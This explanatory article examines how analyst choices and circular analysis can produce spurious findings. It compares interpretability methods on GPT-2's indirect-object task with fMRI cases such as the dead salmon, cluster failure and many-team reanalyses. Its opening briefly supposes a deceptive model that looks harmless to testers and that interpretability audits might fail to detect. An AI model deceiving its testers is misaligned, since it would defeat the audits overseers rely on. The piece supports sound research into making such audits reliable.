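# Researcher degrees of freedom and circular analysis in AI interpretability

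## What do interpretability researchers measure, and where must they choose?

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and training sets its millions or billions of parameters automatically. No programmer decides what each part does, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Researchers in *mechanistic* interpretability look for the specific parts that produce a specific behaviour and try to explain what each part contributes. Many of them are motivated by AI safety. A deceptive model might seem harmless in every conversation a tester tries, but inspecting its internals could in principle reveal the deception. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to do this.

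*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that people increasingly propose interpretability techniques for safety audits and regulatory compliance, and warns that unstable findings could create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that an audit is worth commissioning only because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. It isn't clear that interpretability meets that standard, because getting from a network's raw numbers to a published finding takes a series of choices, most of which have several defensible options. Brain imaging had the same problem earlier, when some common ways of analysing scans turned out to find effects in noise. The question is which of the findings that matter for AI safety would remain if another competent analyst had chosen differently.

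### The parts of a small language model

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for how well it would fit next. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. In a transformer, each token position has its own running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. (The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019.) The model's layers run one after another, and the components in each layer take the current stream, compute something from it and add the result back. *Attention heads* move information from one token position to another, while *MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons) transform the numbers at each position separately. All the numbers computed along the way are called *activations*.

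Because components only add to the residual stream, the output of an early one stays available to every later one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore represents the model as a *computation graph*, whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs across 12 layers, and Mahale counts 32,491 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of each node and arrives at roughly 590,000 edges for the same model. So before running any experiment, the analyst has already chosen whether to treat token positions separately.

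### One sentence and six methods

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". This task, called *indirect object identification* (IOI), has become the field's standard exercise. It can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

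To score the model, Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". This *logit difference* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), however, reports about 80% accuracy for the same model on the same task. Both figures can be right, because the 99.3% comes from comparing only the two names, and the model may give some other word a higher probability than either. Its average probability for the right name was 49%. The prompts may also have differed.

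Most experiments on the task also need a *corrupted* sentence, which is similar to the original but lacks the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", which has no right answer because no name repeats.

*Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the original sentence but overwrites the output of one head with the saved version. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 1, that head carried information the answer depended on. If nothing changes, the information passed through other components, or a second head carried it as well. The researcher repeats this for each head, layer and token position of interest.

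Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the original run into the corrupted one, to see which ones restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose a late head needs input from both of two earlier heads. Breaking either earlier head in the original run spoils the answer, so both appear important. Repairing only one of them in the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, so neither appears important. If either earlier head would be enough on its own, the pattern reverses. Two analysts who patch in opposite directions can therefore get different lists of important heads, each correct but possibly incomplete.

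*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation with zeros, with an average, or with a value from another input (which is patching). Zeros remove everything the head was supplying, including the information that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and settled on the head's average over the three-name sentences. That average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the information that a name comes next, but removes the information about which name it is.

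They worked backwards from the output with a refined form of patching and identified a *circuit*, a small part of the computation graph (26 heads) that they held responsible for the behaviour. Some heads flag the second "John" as a repeat. Others use that flag to turn attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, the team ablated every head outside it, and 87% of the logit difference remained. That percentage is the circuit's *faithfulness*. But when they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over. They also left the MLPs intact throughout, although the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

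A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. On IOI, a researcher might record the residual stream at the last token of a few thousand sentences and train a classifier to tell whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. High accuracy would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the known weaknesses of probing.

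To build a *steering vector*, the researcher could average the activations over sentences whose answer is "Mary" and subtract the average over sentences whose answer is "John". The researcher then adds this vector to the residual stream while the model processes a "John" sentence. The vector steers the model if the output changes to "Mary".

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. One item, an *SAE feature*, might be active mainly on names that have occurred before, and a researcher would then infer the label "repeated name" from examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly distinguishes heads and neurons, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

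### How fast the choices multiply

| Choice | Options an analyst could defend on the IOI task |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Which templates and names; "Mary" first, "John" first, or both |
| Corruption | Swap the two names, change one, or replace all three |
| Direction | Break the original run or repair the corrupted one |
| Unit | Whole components (nodes) or single connections (edges) |
| Layer and token position | One, several or all |
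| Ablation value | Zero, average, random noise, or another run's activation |
| Metric | Logit difference, log-probability, probability, rank of the right answer, or the change in the whole output distribution |
| Threshold | How large an effect earns a component its place in the circuit |
| Seed | Which random sample of prompts, or which random start for training |
| Probe or steering vector | Type of classifier; strength of the push |
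| SAE | Width of the dictionary, how few items may be active, how to label them |

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment measures. Suppose the original prompt is "Mary and John … John", with the answer "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the answer to "John" and also moves it from the first name to the second, so patching will pick out components that track either the name or its position. Changing the prompt to "John and Mary … Mary" also makes the answer "John" but keeps it in first place, so patching will miss components that track only position.

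The choice of metric matters in a similar way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, while its contribution to the logit difference stays the same. They trust the logit difference most, but a patch that merely damages the model can raise it by lowering the wrong answer's score, so the damage looks like an improvement.

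Now take a modest case. An analyst considers three corruptions, two ablation values, nodes or edges, all token positions or only selected ones, three metrics and three thresholds:

$$3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 216$$

Each of the 216 is a *specification*, one complete set of analysis choices, and none of the choices on the list is unusual. With five random seeds for each, the total is 1,080.

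Actual lists of these choices are longer. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) broke ablation alone into six choices. The options they list give 384 combinations, not counting the choice of metric, though some take too much compute to run. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same combination. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and crossed 7 search objectives, 22 pairings of ablation and corruption, 2 prompt variants, 5 seeds, 4 metrics and 3 thresholds. That makes 18,480 specifications for one model and one task, and the resulting circuits often differed.

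Different specifications sometimes address different questions, so disagreement between their results is not always a fault. Miller and colleagues explain that researchers should ablate with zeros if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, and with averages if they want only the choice between names. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) accept this openly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and define a circuit partly by the method used to find it. The problem arises when a paper reports "the IOI circuit" and readers cannot tell which of these questions it addresses.

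### Four statistical terms

*Researcher degrees of freedom* are the defensible choices an analyst makes in getting from raw data to a reported result. The term comes from psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) compared how about 30 articles treated implausibly fast reaction times. Some researchers discarded times under 100 milliseconds, while others used cut-offs of 150, 200 or 300. A researcher could justify any of these.

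A *false positive* is a finding of an effect where none exists. Simmons and colleagues produced one on purpose. Students listened to either a control song or the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four", and in the analysis the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by birth date. The result was statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the song had no effect. Researchers who use this threshold expect false positives in 5% of tests where no effect exists. In simulations, four common liberties (a second outcome measure, a few extra participants, an optional control for gender, and an optional third condition) together raised that rate to 61%.

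*Circular analysis*, or double dipping, means using the same data to select what to study and to measure the effect in what was selected. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, list it among the errors that recur in published papers. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affects some behaviour, and sampling noise gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of the 144 measurements will typically be about 0.26. An analyst who picks that head and reports 0.26 is reporting noise as an effect. On *held-out data*, meaning prompts not used in the selection, the head's measured effect would average zero.

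A *null model* is a system or dataset known to lack the effect being studied. Running the same analysis on it shows what results the method gives when there is nothing to find. For a neural network, a natural null model is the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this approach with BERT, an older language model from Google. A simple probe trained on a fully randomised BERT's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict with nontrivial accuracy whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations kept some information about the input words, which are themselves informative about sentiment. A probe on the trained model therefore has to beat the random network's score, not just chance.

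### Why honesty is no protection

All of this can happen without fraud. Simmons and colleagues assume that most researchers are honest, and they blame ambiguity about the right analysis together with the wish to find something. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, came to regret words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they suggest a researcher who tries one analysis after another and publishes the best, so researchers who know they didn't do this wrongly conclude that the problem doesn't affect them.

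Let $y$ be the data, $\varphi$ the analysis choices and $T$ the test. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes $T(y;\varphi)$. A researcher who fishes computes $T(y;\varphi_j)$ for many $j$ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think the usual case is a single test, $T(y;\varphi(y))$, whose analysis choices depend on the data.

Suppose an analyst looks at the IOI results, sees a clearer effect in sentences that put "Mary" first, thinks of a good reason to concentrate on those sentences, and runs one test. If the other half had looked clearer, the analyst would have found a good reason to test that half instead. If the effect is not real, the chance of a false positive is therefore about the same as if the analyst had tested both halves and kept the better result. That chance is nearly 10% ($1 - 0.95^2$), not the 5% the analyst believes it is. With ten independent subsets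 to choose from, it is about 40%.

The same thing happens gradually over the life of a project. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. Interpretability work follows much the same pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda separate an exploratory phase, in which the researcher patches components one at a time to get ideas, from a confirmatory phase that tests the resulting hypothesis. Researchers need exploration to find circuits, but the confirmation is much weaker evidence if they have already used the same data to choose the prompts, metric and threshold.

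Gelman and Loken acknowledge that researcher degrees of freedom matter less when effects are large and measurements precise, and a logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences is not a sampling accident. But adding more sentences does not settle whether an analyst should ablate with zeros or with averages.

The edited version of their essay, American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), describes how the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl tested their own finding before publishing it. They had found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. They repeated the study with a large new sample and specified the whole analysis in advance. Based on their first estimate, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, but the result was *p* = 0.59.

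## How did fMRI studies find effects in noise?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there, and the scanner can detect this because oxygen changes the blood's magnetic properties. Every two or three seconds, the scanner records the signal in about 100,000 *voxels*, small blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. Almost any task engages much of the brain, so researchers usually compare two tasks, such as reading words and looking at meaningless patterns, and test each voxel for a difference. Because no paper can discuss 100,000 results individually, researchers pick out the voxels that seem to respond and analyse only those in detail. Every measurement contains noise, so their selection depends partly on chance.

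Between 2009 and 2016, four groups of researchers showed that fMRI studies could find effects in noise because of three faults that are easy to confuse. Some fMRI researchers tested thousands of voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Some used the same scans to choose voxels and to measure the effect in them, which is circular analysis. Others did correct for the number of tests, but with a wrong *null distribution*, the range of results to expect when there is no effect. A study that avoids one of these faults can still have the others. These faults add to the problem that researchers can process the scans beforehand in many defensible ways.

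### Thousands of tests on a dead fish

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner. They showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. In each of 8,064 voxels, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests (*p* < 0.001). Sixteen voxels met this threshold, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

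At that threshold, chance alone should produce about eight active voxels in 8,064. Finding sixteen is not very surprising, because researchers *smooth* their scans by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, which makes false positives appear in clumps. Bennett and colleagues counted only groups of at least three voxels, but noise still passed this filter because it was clumped.

The standard protection is to control the *familywise error rate*, the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain. The crudest way is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which would require *p* < 0.000006 for each of the salmon's voxels. Bennett and colleagues used a subtler method, and also tried controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported positives. Neither method left any active voxels, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

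All the major fMRI packages already included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites Carp, who found no formal correction in 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012.

### Selecting and testing with the same scans

A correction for multiple tests protects the claim that some voxels respond. It does not protect whatever the researcher goes on to measure in those voxels. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated this with an experiment in *decoding*, which means training a classifier to tell from a pattern of voxels what a person was seeing or doing. (An interpretability researcher would call the classifier a probe.)

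Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, reflected the kind of object, the judgement task, or both. They first used all the scanner runs to find voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions at *p* < 0.001. They then appeared to split the data properly, training the classifier on odd-numbered runs and testing it on even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the object category and the task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

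They then replaced the brain data with random numbers and got equivalent results. The split had come too late. By selecting voxels on all the runs, the team had kept those whose noise happened to look similar in the odd and even runs, so the classifier could "predict" the test noise from the training noise. When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, the picture changed:

| What the classifier decoded | Voxels selected on all runs | Voxels selected without the test runs |
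|---|---|---|
| Object category, real scans | Over 90% | About 75% |
| Judgement task, real scans | Over 90% | Chance |
| Either one, random numbers | Over 90% | Chance |

The object-category effect was real, and the result without circular selection matched an earlier study. Circular selection had inflated that effect and produced a false task effect that looked about equally strong. Circularity is therefore harder to deal with than a simple false positive, because confirming that an effect exists does not show that its published size is right, and a reader who sees only the circular results can't tell which effects would disappear.

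A second demonstration used a region that was truly active and a selection step that properly corrected for multiple tests. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels, with a block of 100 that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the block by selecting voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, but the measured difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, and at the 1% level in 9.

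The error came from voxels at the edges of the region. A borderline voxel was more likely to be selected if noise happened to raise its response to A, so the region's measured response to A was too high. Selecting voxels by their combined response to A and B can still introduce bias, even though it seems to treat the conditions equally. If the experiment includes fewer trials of B, the estimates for B are noisier, so voxels whose B response is raised by noise pass more often, and B looks stronger than it is. It is safer to select voxels using some runs and measure their responses in others.

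Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked how common circular analysis was by reading all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*). They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. A paper's main claim may not depend on the circular part, and the distortion may be small, so the team did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. But they thought the incentives were bad, and called circularity "the error that beautifies results".

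Researchers already knew not to test a classifier on its training data, because with 100 voxels and 100 data points, a linear classifier can always separate two groups perfectly, even if the data are pure noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no published brain study that had made this mistake. They argue that choosing voxels is a milder version of the same mistake, with each voxel given a weight of one or zero.

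### Correlations that were too high

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) found the same fault by examining published correlations in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and one region's response to angry speech. Taken literally, 0.96 would mean that one brain region's response accounts for 92% of the variation in that trait between people.

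Their suspicion rested on *reliability*, which is how well a measurement agrees with itself when researchers repeat it. Unreliable measurements weaken any correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality scales at about 0.8 and that of single-voxel fMRI measurements at about 0.7, both somewhat generous estimates. With those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between brain activity and a personality trait should produce an observed correlation just under 0.75 on average. A small study can exceed that by luck, but many of the 274 correlations they collected from 55 articles were higher.

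The methods sections were too vague to explain this, so they emailed the researchers and got replies covering 53 of the articles. In 28 of them, the researchers had correlated the trait with every voxel separately, kept the voxels with the strongest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels, calculated from the same data. Most of the implausibly high values came from these 28 articles.

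Vul and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on random numbers for 10 imaginary people with 10,000 voxels each, keeping voxels with a positive correlation at *p* < 0.01. With only 10 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.7 to pass that threshold. Around 100 voxels will pass by chance, so the researcher is certain to report a high correlation.

The same procedure can create a difference between groups. One study reported that jealousy correlated with activity in the insula at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and with activity in another region at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the insula voxel because of its correlation in men, and the other voxel because of its correlation in women. Selection inflated only one correlation in each region, so random data could have produced the same apparent sex difference.

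The paper drew several replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that most of these studies had tested every voxel once, with a correction for the number of voxels, rather than performing two tests. The printed correlations and scatterplots, they argued, only described the voxels that passed. They thought the inflation was modest and that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.*, also considered the criticism overstated and said that its main points, including the need to account for multiple tests, were already familiar.

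The single-test defence is right that, if the correction is sound, a voxel that passes is legitimate evidence of a correlation above zero. But it does not justify the reported 0.88, which nearly every reader will take as an estimate of how strong the relationship is.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated, probably by more than Vul and colleagues thought, but blamed small samples. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and a researcher tests 20 people in 10 regions chosen in advance from anatomy. To pass a corrected threshold of *p* < 0.005, an observed correlation must reach about 0.6. Only 13% of such tests pass, and their correlations average 0.69. The significant results therefore greatly exaggerate the correlation even though the researcher did not choose the regions circularly. With a stricter threshold of 0.001 and a true correlation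 of 0.3, the significant correlations average 0.73.

Small samples can also make a widespread effect look local. If half the brain correlates with a trait at 0.3, a study of 20 people will probably detect only one or two spots and report very strong correlations there. In one example Yarkoni cites, a study of 14 people found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a follow-up with 53 people found −0.28.

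Yarkoni's explanation still involves selection, since the inflation appears only when researchers single out the results that passed the significance threshold. But it reveals a weakness in one of the remedies Vul and colleagues proposed, choosing voxels using half of each person's scanner runs and measuring the correlation in the other half. This removes noise that differs between runs. However, if the 20 volunteers happen to be an unusual group, the correlation stays too high because both halves come from the same people. Correcting that requires testing new people.

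Vul and colleagues were right that the published correlations were too high, and their critics accepted at least some inflation. But Vul and colleagues did not show that most of the relationships did not exist, and they said many were probably real but much weaker than reported. How many were entirely false depended on whether the corrections for multiple tests had worked.

### When the correction itself is wrong

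The social-rejection study required clusters of at least 10 voxels, each at *p* < 0.005, and claimed that this kept the false positive rate below one in a million per voxel. Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise with the same settings and found a cluster that large in nearly every run. The minimum should have been 41 voxels. They suspected that the 10-voxel minimum came from misreading a table meant for flat, single-slice images.

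Testing clusters is reasonable in principle, because real activity tends to cover many neighbouring voxels. The researcher sets a first threshold for individual voxels, groups neighbouring voxels that pass it into clusters, and tests whether noise would produce a cluster that large less than 5% of the time. This requires an estimate of how large clusters of noise usually get. The common software packages calculated it with a mathematical formula, which researchers had mostly checked on simulated noise.

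Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, checked how often standard fMRI analyses produce false positives, using real brain scans of people who had rested in the scanner with no task. They invented a task schedule and analysed the scans as if the volunteers had followed it. They drew 20 healthy people at random and compared 10 of them with the other 10, so any significant difference was a false positive. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted how many analyses produced a significant difference. The 2016 study covered 3 million analyses in the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. An earlier version, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), describes the method in detail.

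The false positive rate should have been 5%. Tests of individual voxels stayed at or below that, but tests of clusters reached rates as high as 70%. With a first threshold of *p* = 0.01, the cluster rates were often 50% or more, while at *p* = 0.001 they were much lower, though usually still above 5%. FSL's default was 0.01 and SPM's was 0.001, so researchers who kept the default settings faced very different error rates depending on their software. The popular rule of thumb of *p* < 0.001 and at least 10 voxels, which involves no formal correction, gave a false positive in 50% to 90% of analyses with nearly all the tools.

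The formula failed because it assumed that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain and that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve. Real scans violate both assumptions. The similarity falls off more slowly than the curve, so noise forms large clusters more often than the formula predicts. The error is worst with a loose first threshold, which produces larger clusters.

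A *permutation test* avoids both assumptions. It shuffles the volunteers between the two groups many times and builds the null distribution from the size of the largest cluster in each shuffle. This kept the error rate at 5% when Eklund and colleagues compared two groups, but didn't always do so when they tested whether a single group showed any activity.

Critics disputed how much this mattered. In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field theory*, Flandin and Friston (2016) accepted that cluster tests fail, but only when the first threshold is loose. They also doubted that resting scans were a true null for single-group tests. If everyone's signal drifts similarly at the start of a scan, and the imaginary task has the same schedule for everyone, the analysis may detect a real shared drift. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017),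 Cox, Chen and colleagues, who include AFNI's developers, argued that typical error rates were far lower than the worst ones, and called the emphasis on the worst "unnecessarily alarmist".

To address the objection about shared drift, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, gave each person a different random schedule with two imaginary tasks, but the error rates did not fall. The critics' concern about the null data did have some basis. In scans from one of the three sites, Oulu in Finland, a large vein produced false activity in the same place in many people, and the permutation test's error rate reached 5% there only after the team had trained a program to remove such artefacts. These artefacts can't explain the failure in comparisons between two random groups, because an artefact common to everyone cancels out.

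Headlines exaggerated the problem, announcing that a software bug might have invalidated 15 years of brain research. *Cluster failure* itself had originally said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature. Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, pointed out that a 70% chance of at least one false positive in an analysis does not mean that 70% of published positives are false.

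Nichols wrote on the NISOx blog, in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), that he regretted the number. The journal at first declined to print a correction, then agreed. The new sentence questions "the validity of a number of fMRI studies" and mentions weakly significant results in particular. Nichols also made a rough estimate of how many papers had used cluster tests with a first threshold of 0.01 or looser:

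$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600$$

The factors are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that tested clusters, and the share of those that used the loose threshold. By the same arithmetic, about 13,000 papers had used no correction. This problem, which the dead salmon study demonstrated, was therefore several times as common as the cluster-testing problem that made the headlines. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues revised the estimate for the loose threshold to about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

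A finding on either list may still be true. Eklund and colleagues think that large clusters with *p*-values far below 0.05 could survive a better analysis, but that results just under 0.05 deserve great scepticism. In 2009, Vul and colleagues expected that most researchers could redo the analysis from their archived scans. By 2018, Eklund and colleagues had concluded that most published findings could never be checked, because so few researchers had archived and shared their data.

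## How much did fMRI results depend on the analyst, and what is a multiverse analysis?

A researcher who avoids all the faults described so far can still analyse the same scans in many defensible ways. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, each of the four liberties alone raised the false positive rate to between 8% and 13%, but all four together raised it to 61%, and an fMRI analysis has far more than four steps.

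### One experiment and 34,560 maps

Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, tested how much those steps matter. He had already surveyed 241 published fMRI studies and counted 207 different combinations of design and analysis steps. Now he took the scans of 13 people from a published study of self-control. The volunteers pressed a button on most trials but had to hold back when they got a stop signal, and Carp compared their brain activity when they held back with their activity when they pressed. He chose ten steps on which published studies differ, such as how much to smooth the scans and how to allow for head movement, and gave each step two to four options:

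$$2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 6{,}912$$

He then put each of the 6,912 results through five corrections for multiple tests, which made 34,560 maps of significant activity.

No voxel was significant in every map, but 90% of voxels were significant in at least one. A researcher could therefore have chosen an analysis that showed activity in almost any given part of the brain, or one that showed none there. The choice of correction for multiple comparisons alone made a large difference. The median map showed activity in 12.8% of the brain with a cluster test and a loose first threshold of *p* < 0.01, but in only 0.16% with a strict correction for individual voxels, although both methods aimed for the same 5% error rate.

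Some results were stable. The right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that earlier work had linked to self-control, contained voxels that were significant in up to 77% of the maps, and one part of the right temporal lobe reached 93%. The strength and exact position of the response varied with the analysis, and within the inferior frontal gyrus the strongest response appeared at 223 different points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this region responds, but not for any particular coordinates.

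Carp stressed that this flexibility produces false positives only if researchers report their analyses selectively, and he knew of no direct evidence that fMRI researchers did. But he thought they could report selectively without noticing, for instance by adjusting the settings until a new experiment agreed with earlier ones. He also generated the combinations himself, so his results don't show how much real analysts would differ.

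### Seventy teams and one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, tested how much fMRI results depend on the analyst by giving the same scans to 70 teams, all but one of which had published fMRI research. The scans came from 108 people who accepted or rejected a series of gambles, each with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. The possible losses were half the size of the possible gains for half of these people, and covered the same range as the gains for the other half.

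The teams tested nine predefined hypotheses about three brain regions. Earlier studies had linked the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the ventral striatum to the size of a possible gain, and the amygdala to negative emotions. Each team had up to 100 days to analyse the scans as it normally would and give a yes-or-no answer for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Teams saying yes, smaller losses | Teams saying yes, equal range |
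|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain | 37% | 21% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain | 23% | 33% |
| vmPFC activity falls as the possible loss grows | 84% | 33% |
| Amygdala activity rises with the possible loss | 6% | 6% |

Six percent of teams reported support for the ninth hypothesis, that the amygdala responds more strongly to losses in the equal-range group than in the other group.

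No two teams used the same workflow. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would give 50%. Two teams picked at random would give opposite answers to about 30% of the questions, and would have a 47% chance of disagreeing on the first question in the table. Hanson (2022), in *The Failure of Blobology*, thinks the yes-or-no format is partly to blame and points out that the same figures amount to 80% agreement. Much of that agreement comes from the three amygdala hypotheses, which nearly every team rejected. Without them, an average of 27% of teams disagreed with the majority.

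Researchers in the field overestimated how many teams would say yes. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran prediction markets in which researchers bet on this share. For the ventral striatum in the smaller-losses group, where the true share was 23%, outsiders predicted 88% and researchers who had analysed the data themselves predicted 74%.

The choices responsible for the disagreement were hard to identify. Teams with smoother final maps were more likely to report a positive result. Teams using the FSL software had nearly seven times the odds of a positive result as teams using SPM, but that difference was not consistent in a second analysis. Starting from a shared, already cleaned version of the scans made no significant difference. Some of the variation came from mistakes. Seven teams' maps for the effect of gains in the smaller-losses group showed the opposite pattern to most others, and four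 of those teams had failed to separate the response to the size of the gain from the brain's general response to the task. Competent analysts making only defensible choices would therefore differ less than these teams did.

### Why similar maps gave different answers

Before a team decides which voxels are significant, it has a map with a test statistic for every voxel. The teams' maps agreed much better than their yes-or-no answers did. For the effect of gains in the smaller-losses group, 50 of the 64 usable maps formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.67. Yet within that cluster, 38% of teams said yes to the vmPFC hypothesis and 62% said no.

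Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, redrew nine of the teams' maps to show why the teams disagreed. Most of the maps had similar patterns of high and low activity but differed in overall strength. Suppose the threshold is 3, and the highest value in the region is 3.2 in one team's map and 2.8 in another's. The first team would answer yes and the second no, even though their maps are nearly identical. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the thresholds created most of the apparent disagreement, and they want researchers to print the weaker results faintly instead of hiding them.

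They are right about the patterns, but the differences in strength were real. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to every team's maps, the results still varied about as much as the teams' own answers. Under one such rule, 56% of the maps supported the hypothesis about vmPFC and losses in the equal-range group. A safety auditor, or anyone else who needs a yes or a no, would still get an answer that depends on the team.

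Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also pooled the maps statistically. The pooled map supported the one hypothesis that most teams had accepted, as well as the three hypotheses about the vmPFC and striatum in the equal-range group, which only 21% to 33% of teams had accepted. Counting votes can therefore miss an effect that many analyses suggest but few detect on their own. However, Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025) point out in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* that combining similar analyses of one dataset can make the evidence look stronger without any new data.

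### A similar test with another kind of scan

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (Yücel, Luke and colleagues, 2025), 38 teams analyzed two fNIRS datasets, and again no two used the same pipeline.

Teams agreed more this time, at least on group averages. At least 80% of teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about people listening to speech, noise or silence. Of the teams that tested whether speech activates the left auditory cortex, 81% found that it does. Results for individuals were much less consistent. Tapping the fingers of one hand is well established to activate the motor cortex on the opposite side, but on average only 44% to 54% of teams found this in a given person, depending on how they grouped the trials. The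 figures were 52% to 59% for people with clean signals and 31% to 47% for people with noisy ones.

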